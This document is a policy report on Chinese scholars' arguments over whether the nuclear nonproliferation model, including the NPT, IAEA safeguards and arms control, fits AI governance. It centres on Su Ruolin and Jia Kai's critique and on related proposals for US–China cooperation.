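# Chinese scholarly arguments over whether the nuclear nonproliferation analogy fits AI

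## What is the nuclear comparison, and who in China is debating it?

The nuclear comparison is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) resembles nuclear technology closely enough for governments to manage the two in similar ways. People who make it usually argue that both technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military applications, and fear that both could do catastrophic harm. Some propose an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Since 2023 Chinese scholars of international security and technology policy have argued over how far the comparison holds and what, if anything, follows from it.

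English-language surveys can easily miss the Chinese debate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, but searched only for texts in English. Its main finding, that many authors use the comparison without claiming a close likeness, still helps in reading the Chinese texts. These authors borrow concepts such as deterrence, study nuclear policies that failed, or cite the radical plans of the 1940s to open discussion of radical plans for AI. A scholar who thinks AI and nuclear weapons are very different may therefore still find something in the nuclear record worth copying.

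### The treaty, the agency and the deals between rivals

Governments use treaties, inspections and export controls, together called the nonproliferation regime, to try to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more states and to non-state actors such as terrorists. The core of the regime is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, publishes. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition, and any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

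The five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help anyone else get them (Article I). The other states promise not to make or acquire any (Article II), and they accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear activities so that nobody can secretly divert material to a bomb (Article III). In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, every party must facilitate the exchange of equipment and knowledge for it (Article IV), and all parties, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race (Article VI).

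Some of these promises are much firmer than others. The original parties without weapons had to start negotiating inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring them into effect within eighteen months of starting. Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. Any party may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Chinese authors object to rules that hold latecomers back, but the treaty's 1967 cutoff favours China. In AI, China is at a disadvantage because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to it.

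The IAEA is older than the treaty. Its Statute opened for signature in October 1956, and the agency was founded in 1957 to promote atomic energy as well as to contain it. Under the Statute, the IAEA helps members with materials, training and research for peaceful projects, and sets safety standards to protect health and property. It also runs safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the material, which is physical and therefore countable. The host government may send its own officials with the inspectors, provided that they do not delay the work.

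If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the agency's Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board tells the country to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If nothing changes, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials, and the members can suspend the country's privileges. Anything harsher is up to the Security Council, whose five veto-holding members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

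Under its Statute, the IAEA applies safeguards only to its own projects and where states request them. The NPT made safeguards compulsory, but only for parties without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect the countries that are behind in AI and let the leading powers decide what to open to inspection.

Nonproliferation aims to keep third parties from getting weapons, while arms control consists of agreements between rivals, usually already armed, to limit weapons or reduce the risk of war. Péczeli (2024), a specialist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, traces the idea of arms control to a 1961 book by the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They held that arms control and deterrence are compatible because a state uses both for its own security. A government can therefore want arms control with an adversary it distrusts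 while continuing to arm against it.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison list several limits that Washington and Moscow accepted during the Cold War. The two governments agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. They stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. In 1972 they limited missile defences so that neither would feel pressure to strike first, and in 1987 they agreed to scrap a whole class of intermediate-range weapons. Kissinger and Allison also include the NPT, as perhaps the most consequential item, because the two superpowers had concluded that the spread of weapons to other states threatened them both. By the essay's count, 186 countries have pledged not to have nuclear arsenals, and nine have them.

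Chinese authors writing about AI treat nonproliferation and arms control differently, though an American strategist looking back might naturally see them as a single policy. Counting a scholar for or against "the nuclear model" therefore requires knowing which half is in dispute. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear-technology analogy"), direct much of their criticism at nonproliferation, which they think unsuited to a technology that spreads as AI does. Qi Haotian of Peking University looks to arms control instead, and suggests that Beijing and Washington learn from the American–Soviet hotline. Qi's suggestion appears in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection on the two countries' AI policies by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues.

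### How the comparison reached AI in 2023

Researchers had compared AI with nuclear technology for years. Hatz's review goes back to a 2015 study of Leo Szilard, the physicist who tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret before the bomb existed. In 2023, people with power over AI or a platform at the United Nations began using the comparison in their proposals.

On 22 May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for future AI systems far more capable than any that existed. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or of compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). It could require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and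 restrict how widely they released a system. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would then make it law. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would need no licences or audits. This reverses the NPT's inspection rule, because the inspections would apply only to the most advanced developers.

Two months later, on 18 July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised the idea with governments at the Security Council's first debate on AI, though he went less far than later summaries suggest. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and named three possible models for it: the IAEA; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change,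 which assesses research but, unlike the IAEA, does not carry out inspections.

Kissinger and Allison's essay followed in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October. It proposed that the American and Chinese presidents first discuss arms control privately, advised by a group of scientists from both countries. An agency comparable to the IAEA was a longer-term goal for formal negotiations. Su and Jia write that Guterres drew on Kissinger and Allison's views when he called for an IAEA-like regulator, but the essay they cite came out almost three months after his speech. The error makes the proposals look more like a single campaign than the dates support, though it does not affect Su and Jia's objections to the comparison.

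All these proposers except OpenAI's leaders explained where the comparison fails. Guterres warned that the public already had powerful models, that AI tools can cross borders with very little trace, and that private companies lead the field to an extent with few parallels in strategic technology. Kissinger and Allison also cited the role of companies and the difficulty of observing software, and added that AI moves too fast for negotiations that last decades. They judged the differences "at least as significant as the similarities". Chinese critics who raise these points are therefore repeating what Guterres, Kissinger and Allison already acknowledged. The dispute is over how much the differences matter, and whether the right response is to modify the proposed agency, borrow something else from the nuclear age, or drop the model.

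### The Chinese participants

Much of the Chinese argument comes from a few universities and institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded in November 2018, has had a group working on AI since 2019. It runs a track-two dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Washington, meaning unofficial talks between experts whose results may reach their governments. The two had held fourteen rounds by June 2026, when CISS published the collection by Xiao and colleagues. The Chinese and American presidents had agreed in Beijing a month earlier to open government talks on AI, and the contributors offered their experience of the unofficial talks as a guide.

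Tsinghua's influence extends beyond this centre. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) identify Tsinghua as the association's organisational centre, noting that its telephone number and postal address are Tsinghua's.

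The table below lists the participants whose job titles appear in the two Chinese publications named so far. The job titles are as of June 2026, except Su's and Jia's, which are as of 2025.

| Institution | Scholar | Post | Subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University (CISS) | Xiao Qian | Deputy director | AI safety in US–China relations |
| Tsinghua University (CISS) | Sun Chenghao | Associate research fellow | Ways to widen US–China cooperation |
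| Tsinghua University (CISS) | Dong Ting | Associate research fellow | AI-generated disinformation |
| Peking University | Qi Haotian | Tenured associate professor, School of International Studies | Military AI |
| Tongji University, Shanghai | Lu Chuanying | Professor and deputy dean, School of Political Science and International Relations | American and Chinese routes to general-purpose AI |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Su Ruolin and Jia Kai | Associate professors, School of International and Public Affairs | The nuclear comparison itself |

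Only Su and Jia make the nuclear comparison their main subject. The other texts mention it, if at all, while giving advice about something else, so they are better evidence of what their writers would borrow from the nuclear age than of what those writers think about the comparison as a whole. Su and Jia's article appeared in *国际政治研究* ("Studies of International Politics"), a Peking University bimonthly, but both work in Shanghai, so it should not count as a Peking University view.

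Participants in the debate also come from three other institutions. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a state-affiliated think tank in Beijing that studies foreign and security policy. Fudan University in Shanghai has long studied the United States. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the central government's research academy for the social sciences and humanities.

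The Chinese government supports discussions within the United Nations framework about an international body to govern AI. This position is part of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

### How far a text shows its author's own view

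That position leaves the design of such a body open, so a scholar can favour or oppose a nuclear model without contradicting the government. Even so, a text may not show exactly what its author believes. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, often as advisers to senior Party leaders. Such academics write partly to persuade officials and, in English or in joint papers, partly to persuade foreigners.

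A journal article gives the best view of a scholar's own reasoning because it has room to set out an argument and answer objections, and its footnotes show what the author has read. Su and Jia thank the journal's anonymous reviewers and accept responsibility for the text themselves. They also acknowledge a grant from the National Social Science Fund, which is state money. Their independence seems clearest where they say something inconvenient for the Chinese government, which promotes AI hard. They concede that AI deserves its priority today, but warn that a country fixed on it could miss the next disruptive technology.

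Think-tank reports are shorter and meant to influence policy. The essays by Xiao and colleagues are individually signed and differ in emphasis, but CISS also takes commissions from the foreign, science and finance ministries. Its contributors recommend steps that officials could take soon, so they may leave out ideas that they find convincing but think have no chance of being adopted. CISS also publishes digests of foreign writing. One from August 2023, *国际智库及媒体对人工智能国际治理动态分析* ("Developments in foreign think-tank and media views of international AI governance"), summarises an American article that urged Washington to nationalise AI as it had once nationalised the nuclear industry. The digest shows that people at Tsinghua were reading this argument, but it doesn't show that they agreed with it.

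Newspaper essays make one point for a general reader, are often tied to an event, and appear in a press that the state supervises. They are good evidence of what a scholar wanted to say in public at the time. Some are later republished elsewhere. Xiao's contribution to the June 2026 collection opens with speculation about President Trump's coming visit, but the volume's introduction was written after the summit, so Xiao's piece was presumably written as a comment beforehand.

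Track-two papers need the most careful reading. Kissinger and Allison describe the participants in such talks as people chosen for their judgement and fairness but not formally endorsed by their governments. When the two sides publish together, they compromise on wording, and a reader cannot tell who proposed a sentence or who conceded. CISS and Brookings have published a joint interim report, and each has also issued three studies of AI terminology separately. The separate studies are a better guide to what each side means by a term than the joint report, which shows where the two sides could agree.

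A large, separate literature covers the use of AI inside nuclear forces, for example in early warning or in helping commanders decide. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collects Chinese writing on this subject. (Its first author, Fei Su of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is not the Su Ruolin cited elsewhere in this report.) Putting AI into a missile system is a practical danger whether or not AI resembles a missile. Xi and President Biden addressed that danger in November 2024 when they agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not address whether AI should have its own IAEA.

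### One word for safety and security

English separates safety, which concerns accidents and malfunctions, from security, which concerns enemies and deliberate harm. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so a translator has to choose. Under the Chinese text of the initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), states should give equal weight to development and *anquan*, which the Foreign Ministry's English version, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates as "security". But the *anquan* in the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association becomes "safety" in English.

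The ambiguity of *anquan* matters to the nuclear comparison because the IAEA's work covers both safety and security. Its safety standards aim to prevent accidents, while its safeguards aim to catch governments that divert material to weapons. When Su and Jia write of controlling nuclear *anquan*, they mainly mean stopping the spread of weapons, but "nuclear safety" would make an English reader think of reactor accidents. A Chinese call for an AI *anquan* body could likewise mean a laboratory that tests models for faults or an inspectorate that watches for military use, and only the context shows which. Translating Xiao's essay in the CISS collection requires both words. Its title presents AI *anquan* as a subject for Chinese–American cooperation, where "safety" fits. In the body, Xiao warns against too much *anquanhua* (安全化), or "securitisation", the habit of treating a technology primarily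 as a national security matter.

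## Is AI the same kind of technology as nuclear power and nuclear weapons?

The case for likening AI to nuclear technology usually rests on three claims: both are dual-use, both could cause a catastrophe, and both advanced while great powers were competing, which makes governing them urgent. Su and Jia give the fullest Chinese statement of this case early in their 2025 article, before arguing against it. In their account of the reasoning, a technology that surpasses every earlier invention can shift power between states, power on that scale can do irreversible damage, and rivalry between governments makes each advance more consequential.

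Many of the people they name as holding this view are foreign, including Kissinger, Allison and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They cite Chinese authors mostly for individual parts of the argument.

### Dual use, catastrophe and rivalry

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) presents an early Chinese version of the dual-use argument. The association, a non-governmental body in Beijing, wrote the paper for an international workshop and suggested that AI might be the most important dual-use technology of the coming decades. AI could improve the performance of existing weapons, and it could help commanders make decisions or make some decisions on its own. But the association noted that people often compare military AI to electricity, and that nobody could forbid a country to use either.

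Dual use alone is a weak similarity between AI and nuclear technology, since lorries and satellites also have both civilian and military uses. Dual use matters in the nuclear case because a country with a civilian enrichment plant is already part of the way to a bomb, which is why the NPT puts peaceful facilities under safeguards. Civilian and military work are also connected in AI, arguably more closely, because an army can use some commercial models with little modification.

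Su and Jia Kai (2025) cite Jia Zifang and Wang Dong's 2020 paper, *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("How AI affects the form of war, and its strategic significance"), for the claim that AI can change the balance between states. Jia Zifang and Wang's conclusion is milder than that citation suggests. They expect AI to make unmanned units cheaper and more capable, let those units fight in decentralised networks, and speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They think this strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and leaves the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence intact. They are describing an improvement to existing forces, and most strategists would not describe the arrival of nuclear weapons that way.

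Su and Jia make the gap between nuclear and AI catastrophes look wide by comparing the effects of nuclear proliferation on people and nature with fake news and the manipulation of public opinion. A defender of the analogy would choose a graver AI risk. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of America's AI-enabled armaments on China–US strategic stability"), argue that American military AI could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike or make a crisis escalate. But nuclear weapons would cause the resulting catastrophe, so the argument shows why governing military AI is urgent without showing that AI resembles a bomb.

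Ding and Jiang are mainly concerned with rivalry. They expect an arms race in which AI makes weapons harder to control and military programmes less transparent. They advise China to build up AI-enabled forces, promote a global framework for governing AI armaments, and look for common ground with Washington. This combination of military buildup and cooperation is consistent with Schelling and Halperin's thinking on arms control.

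### What a sound analogy needs

Su and Jia begin their reply with structure-mapping theory, a general account of analogy that the American psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. According to the theory, a good analogy matches the relations between things rather than the features of the things themselves. Comparing an atom to the solar system works because in both, a heavier body attracts a lighter one and so keeps it in orbit, even though the nucleus does not share the sun's heat or color. Gentner's "systematicity principle" holds that people prefer such connected relations, especially causal ones, to isolated matches.

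A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and take large, specialised plants to make. Inspectors who account for the material therefore have a chance of noticing a weapons programme before it succeeds, and governments that control the supply can slow one down. Anyone who wants to apply this system to AI has to identify a counterpart to the material and show that it would allow similar detection and control. The fact that both technologies are powerful and frightening doesn't show this.

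Su and Jia argue that the usual comparison fails this test because of what they call the disruptive-technology error. People group AI with nuclear technology because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but that tells us very little about how similar the two are to each other.

Su and Jia consider the comparison between AI and nuclear technology possibly the most misleading kind of analogy. They argue that it involves exaggerating how much AI differs from other current technologies, then looking for traits shared by exceptional technologies from different eras. They find nuclear weapons a particularly poor comparison, quoting the American political scientist Michael Horowitz, who regards such weapons as a rare case of a technology that changed international politics almost regardless of how states used it.

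Su and Jia also trace the comparison to a theory that great powers rise by mastering the "leading sector" of their day before their rivals, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles and Germany with chemicals. If AI and nuclear technology are both leading sectors, governing them alike can seem natural. In response, Su and Jia cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that how widely a technology spreads through an economy also matters. They note that electrification took about fifty years to raise productivity. AI and nuclear technology look much less alike when judged by how widely they are used.

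This is a good objection to anyone who argues that AI needs an IAEA simply because it is revolutionary. It is weaker against a proposal that names a mechanism, as OpenAI's leaders did with their threshold for inspections. Hatz adds that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. By that standard, Su and Jia make rather good use of the nuclear comparison, even though they warn against it.

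Su and Jia suggest that many people compare AI to nuclear technology partly out of habit. Scholars had already likened cyber weapons and drones to nuclear arms, and several prominent writers on AI and war, including Horowitz, had studied nuclear questions first. Other people choose the comparison because it suits a policy they already favour, and it can suit opposite policies. Some conclude that governments must restrain AI as they restrained nuclear technology. Others conclude that AI, like nuclear technology, helps decide national strength, so a country that accepts restraint will fall behind.

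### Production, risk and governance

Su and Jia sum up the differences in a table with three rows, paraphrased here.

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A few closely controlled programmes develop it, for a limited and known range of uses | Many loosely organised developers build on openly shared work, and it spreads more easily |
| Risk | The dangers are clear; regulators know what to fear but not where it is | The dangers are scattered and uncertain; nobody can describe them reliably in advance |
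| Governance | A central authority with strong powers | Overlapping institutions (a "regime complex"), with large differences between countries |

The rows are steps in one argument. The way people produce a technology shapes its risks, and the risks determine what kind of control can work. Su and Jia take part of this reasoning from Denis Hayes, the American environmentalist who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes held that nuclear technology needs a centralised authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suits loose self-organisation. Su and Jia place AI nearer to solar power. That is reasonable as a point about how the technology spreads. But solar panels can't be used to do much harm to other people, so the comparison leaves out the danger that worries people who compare AI to nuclear weapons.

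The governance row only describes how governments regulate AI now, with separate approaches in the European Union, the United States, Britain and China. This doesn't show that AI needs a patchwork of rules, since nuclear technology also had no international inspectorate in 1950.

### Known dangers and unknown ones

The article's most original idea is in the risk row. Su and Jia describe nuclear risk as a problem of "information asymmetry", in which the regulator knows what the risk is but not where it lies. They describe AI risk as a problem of "common ignorance", in which neither the regulator nor anyone else involved can say beforehand what the risk is or where it will appear. Jia had already used this idea with colleagues in a 2023 article on regulating algorithms.

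A government that declares one uranium enrichment plant and secretly builds another creates an information asymmetry. Inspectors know that the danger is enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, and they know what equipment produces it and what a bomb would do. But only the government knows where the second plant is. Declarations, measurements and visits help because they give inspectors information that the government already has.

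As an example of common ignorance, suppose a company releases a language model and a second firm uses it to build an assistant that answers email. Thousands of customers connect the assistant to their calendars and bank accounts. The assistants start replying to one another, and the exchanges trigger payments that no customer wanted. The developer had tested the model and the second firm had tested the assistant, but neither had thought to test what thousands of assistants would do together. An inspector with full access to both companies' files would have found no warning, because neither company had foreseen the problem.

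Su and Jia give several reasons to expect such surprises. Scientists don't fully understand how neural networks learn, and developers adjust them more by experience than from a known chain of cause and effect. The same model may serve as a tutor, a programmer or a customer-service agent, and its makers often can't foresee which uses will matter. The inputs also change, and Su and Jia point out that a shortage of compute was not what held AI research back before large language models took off. They want society to learn to live with this uncertainty, and they favour "agile" regulation, in which officials revise rules as they learn.

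The distinction is useful, but they apply it to AI as a whole, and some AI risks don't fit. *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), an article by Qi Haotian (2025) in the same issue of their journal, sorts the risks more finely, by how serious they are and how easily people can identify them. Military deployment, critical infrastructure and sensitive data rank high for seriousness, while commercial and social services rank lower. Technical faults are usually easy to identify. Complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are hard to identify, and the runaway email assistants would belong with them. On this account, common ignorance describes only part of AI. Qi uses the two scales to derive four kinds of relationship between countries: regulation and prevention, joint development, competitive confrontation, and cautious separation.

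Some identifiable dangers look more like the hidden enrichment plant. Regulators who worry that a model could help someone make a nerve agent know what they fear, but they may not know which models can do it or who is trying. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) identify risks that the two governments share: cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and failures of reliability.

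Some of the contrast may also reflect age, since Su and Jia are comparing nuclear technology, which regulators have studied for decades, with AI, which is still changing quickly. Nuclear technology was once poorly understood too. Hatz reviews several studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had built one.

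### The harm a bad comparison could do

Su and Jia think the comparison is harmful as well as inaccurate. In their view, officials who see AI as something like a nuclear weapon treat it mainly as a security matter, and security research tends to become secret and limited to a few participants. They see this pattern in the debate over whether OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek should publish their models, in which opponents of release cite national security. Su and Jia argue that less openness would slow innovation and widen the gap between those who have AI and those who don't.

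Su and Jia warn that a country fixed on AI could miss the next disruptive technology, and they point to AI's own history. Research goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, but broad agreement that AI would transform society came only in the last few years, and many people still doubted it before 2022. A government that failed to foresee AI's importance may do no better with its successor, and could leave that technology short of money and talent while both go to AI. Su and Jia also warn that public fear can make compromise politically damaging for leaders, and so push them towards a more aggressive foreign policy.

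These claims are plausible, but they don't show how much the nuclear comparison contributes to the problems they describe. Governments would treat AI as a security matter anyway, if only because armies use it. A different comparison wouldn't solve the problem of attention either, since a minister who hears that AI is the new electricity has as much reason to spend heavily on it as one who hears that it is the new atomic bomb. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because comparing AI to electricity gives no reason to keep a model secret.

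### The substitutes, and Fu Ying's article

Su and Jia think AI is too unusual for any one historical comparison, so they offer several in place of the nuclear one. They liken AI to the internet and biotechnology because all three are decentralised, and to electricity and the steam engine because all three have a wide range of uses. Following two Western writers, they also compare it to aspartame and polyethylene, which go into many other products. They suggest food safety, which involves many different standards, as an analogy for regulation. China Daily quoted a participant in a discussion around the February 2025 AI summit in Paris who compared AI to cars and aeroplanes, asking whether the United States could have kept other countries from using them. The participant also likened AI governance to traffic rules.

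Su and Jia recommend these comparisons partly because they don't cause panic. This is an odd criterion, since they want analogies to match in structure, and choosing a comparison for its effect on the audience is close to what they criticise in others. Of their candidates, biotechnology is probably the closest structural match to AI, because it combines very wide civilian use with a small number of extremely dangerous applications.

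For electricity, they cite a 2019 article by Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, published it in English in 2020 as *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations*, the first of its research reports. The article is about how AI affects the international order through the distribution of power between states and the norms they follow.

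Fu was more worried about military AI than a comparison with electricity might suggest. Fu expected a technological lead in AI to turn quickly into an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield, and thought "an algorithm race between AI powers" likely. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, whose 2019 paper drew heavily on Fu's work, likened that race to the American–Soviet arms race but doubted that the major powers could agree to control algorithms as Washington and Moscow had agreed to control arms. Fu also warned that governments without a full understanding of military AI might build "a new Maginot line", a reference to the costly French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

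Fu confined the discussion to AI as it existed in 2019, built on computing power, algorithms and data, and advised against debating possible future systems. OpenAI's leaders proposed their agency for future systems, so Fu's judgement can't settle whether their proposal makes sense.

Fu also drew on nuclear history in a November 2019 speech, recalling that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted some restraint only after crises, some of which threatened humanity, and asking whether the world needed a still greater crisis this time. By then Fu was helping to lead unofficial talks on military AI. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) called on the two countries to develop common norms.

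Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen, Chen Qi and colleagues also take a middle position in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* ("AI's international security challenges and their governance", 2023). Su and Jia cite them when describing the belief that Beijing and Washington can learn from Soviet–American efforts against proliferation. Zhu and colleagues do list the lessons of arms control as one approach to AI, alongside a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons and rules to guide the technology's development, but they expect no single approach to prevail soon. Like Fu, they think rivals might learn from Cold War experience, which is a more modest claim than saying that AI and nuclear weapons are the same kind of technology.

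### Does being general-purpose rule out control?

The argument that AI is too general for nuclear-style control also has American supporters. Horowitz, whom Su and Jia cite repeatedly, makes it with Lauren Kahn in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in almost every sector. They also argue that simply having a nuclear weapon, even a single crude one, transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually as performance improves, much as it does with engines or aircraft carriers. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

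Even if all of that is right, governments might still be able to control a few dangerous capabilities. The NPT protects peaceful nuclear energy and focuses on the steps toward a weapon. Biotechnology, one of the analogies Su and Jia propose instead, has a very wide range of uses, yet the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons, though it has no inspectors. The scheme proposed by OpenAI's leaders would have applied only above a set threshold.

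Su and Jia argue that regulators should target the important components and inputs through which AI spreads, rather than its final forms and functions. They offer this as an alternative to nonproliferation, but a few pages later they describe nuclear governance as control over raw materials and facilities, which are also inputs. Their real objection seems to be that AI's inputs are harder to control, which is separate from whether AI is general-purpose.

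AI's generality does make the dangerous part of the technology very hard to distinguish from the rest. In most reactor fuel, less than 5 per cent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 90 per cent in weapons-grade uranium, so an inspector can measure the difference. There is no such scale for an AI model, because the knowledge of biology that helps it design a vaccine may also help it design a pathogen. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has its weights can undo that training far more easily than they could enrich uranium.

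Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that although a country with more physics PhDs can build weapons more easily, nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. But governments do restrict what some physicists may publish or send abroad, so they already control small parts of a very general body of knowledge.

Identifying a few dangerous capabilities doesn't require a nuclear-style treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander want the American–Chinese talks to concentrate on a short list of shared risks, but they reject an arms-control-style deal and prefer a modest exchange of technical practices. AI's generality is a strong reason not to treat all of it like uranium. The success of narrower controls would depend on whether regulators could recognise the dangerous models and keep them from people who would misuse them.

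## How do private developers and rapid copying change the case?

No terrorist group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon. In an essay replying to Kyle Chan, Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS who also studies international law at Wuhan University, asks how the nuclear system achieved this and whether governments could do the same for dangerous AI. The essay appears in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection Brookings published from its dialogue with CISS. The Chinese version appeared in March 2026 in CISS's *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*, alongside essays by five other Chinese scholars.

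### How the nuclear system restrains non-state actors

The NPT mainly binds governments, but Zheng argues that decades of practice, including strict controls on materials and know-how, also made it very hard for anyone else to acquire a bomb. Export controls, nuclear security conventions and national rules on handling nuclear material made each government responsible for the laboratories, companies and individuals on its territory. The main nuclear powers also agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, which left terrorists few places to operate.

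This account slightly oversimplifies the nuclear case, because the nuclear system also had trouble controlling private business. From the 1980s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through private suppliers in several countries. The UN Security Council did not require every state to pass laws against such trade until 2004, more than thirty years after the NPT. But Khan's customers were states, and the goods were bulky enough for Western governments to intercept a shipload of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003.

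Zheng thinks controlling materials doesn't work for AI because the technology is cheap to obtain, easy to copy and heavily commercial, and because models, compute and data are spread across civilian industry. In the English version, Zheng rules out relying on "quantitative limits or material controls".

It also becomes harder to hold states responsible for what people on their territory do, because states cannot effectively oversee much of this activity. Someone refused in one country can turn to the least regulated system elsewhere, which Zheng calls "security arbitrage". Zheng still wants to keep the nuclear system's principle of state responsibility, and suggests that Beijing and Washington use the UN's new AI bodies to spell out each state's duty to prevent misuse.

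Zheng is most hopeful about agreement between the great powers. China and the United States fear many of the same attacks, and neither has to limit its own AI development to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals. Zheng admits that their 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was largely symbolic, but cites it as a sign that they can still agree about risks neither could accept.

Su and Jia doubt that a similar agreement is possible for AI. During the Cold War, they write, the nuclear powers knew what they were competing over and what they both had to prevent, so their rivalry did not weaken their interest in stopping proliferation. They argue that AI's dangers are too scattered and uncertain for today's rivals to have that shared understanding. This is a fair objection to an agreement about AI in general, but Zheng's proposal covers only a short list of terrible uses. Since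 Zheng wrote, the two governments have moved a little in that direction. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Neither arrangement commits them to withholding anything from third parties.

Zheng's case against controlling materials is weaker for training new models than for using existing ones. According to the English version, most frontier models and computing infrastructure are in China and the United States. A terrorist group could not easily build a rival model, and governments might be able to watch the few places where anyone can. But Xiao Qian points out in the same CISS report that a group can adapt somebody else's frontier model instead of developing its own. A second nuclear bomb, by contrast, needs about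 as much fissile material as the first.

The two versions of Zheng's essay also differ on this point. In the English version, the stated aim is to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities "and enabling inputs", while the Chinese version refers to restricting the most dangerous uses and does not mention inputs. Restricting inputs is a form of material control, so the English version keeps somewhat more of the nuclear system.

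So far, terrorists have mostly used AI for propaganda. Sun Chenghao describes their use of language models as scattered and experimental. After gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue near Moscow in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the attack. Sun also reports that in 2023 Islamic State's media arm issued a guide to using generative AI safely. None of these cases comes close to nuclear terrorism, and the argument for tight controls rests on what later models might let terrorists do.

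### Companies between governments and users

Private companies also build nuclear reactors, so private ownership alone does not distinguish AI from nuclear technology. Reactor companies operate under licence, use material that governments track, and sell mostly to utilities. An AI company can sell its most capable product to the general public or give away the model's weights.

Qi concludes that governance "cannot rely solely on state-to-state commitments". Models, data, skilled people, cloud services and open-source tools all cross borders, and a promise between two governments only indirectly reaches the companies, research groups, platforms and individual developers that sit between regulators and users. Qi therefore wants industry, research institutions and international organisations involved directly. Qi looks to public health, in which national authorities, laboratories and companies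 share early warnings of disease, but doesn't think this approach would transfer directly to AI.

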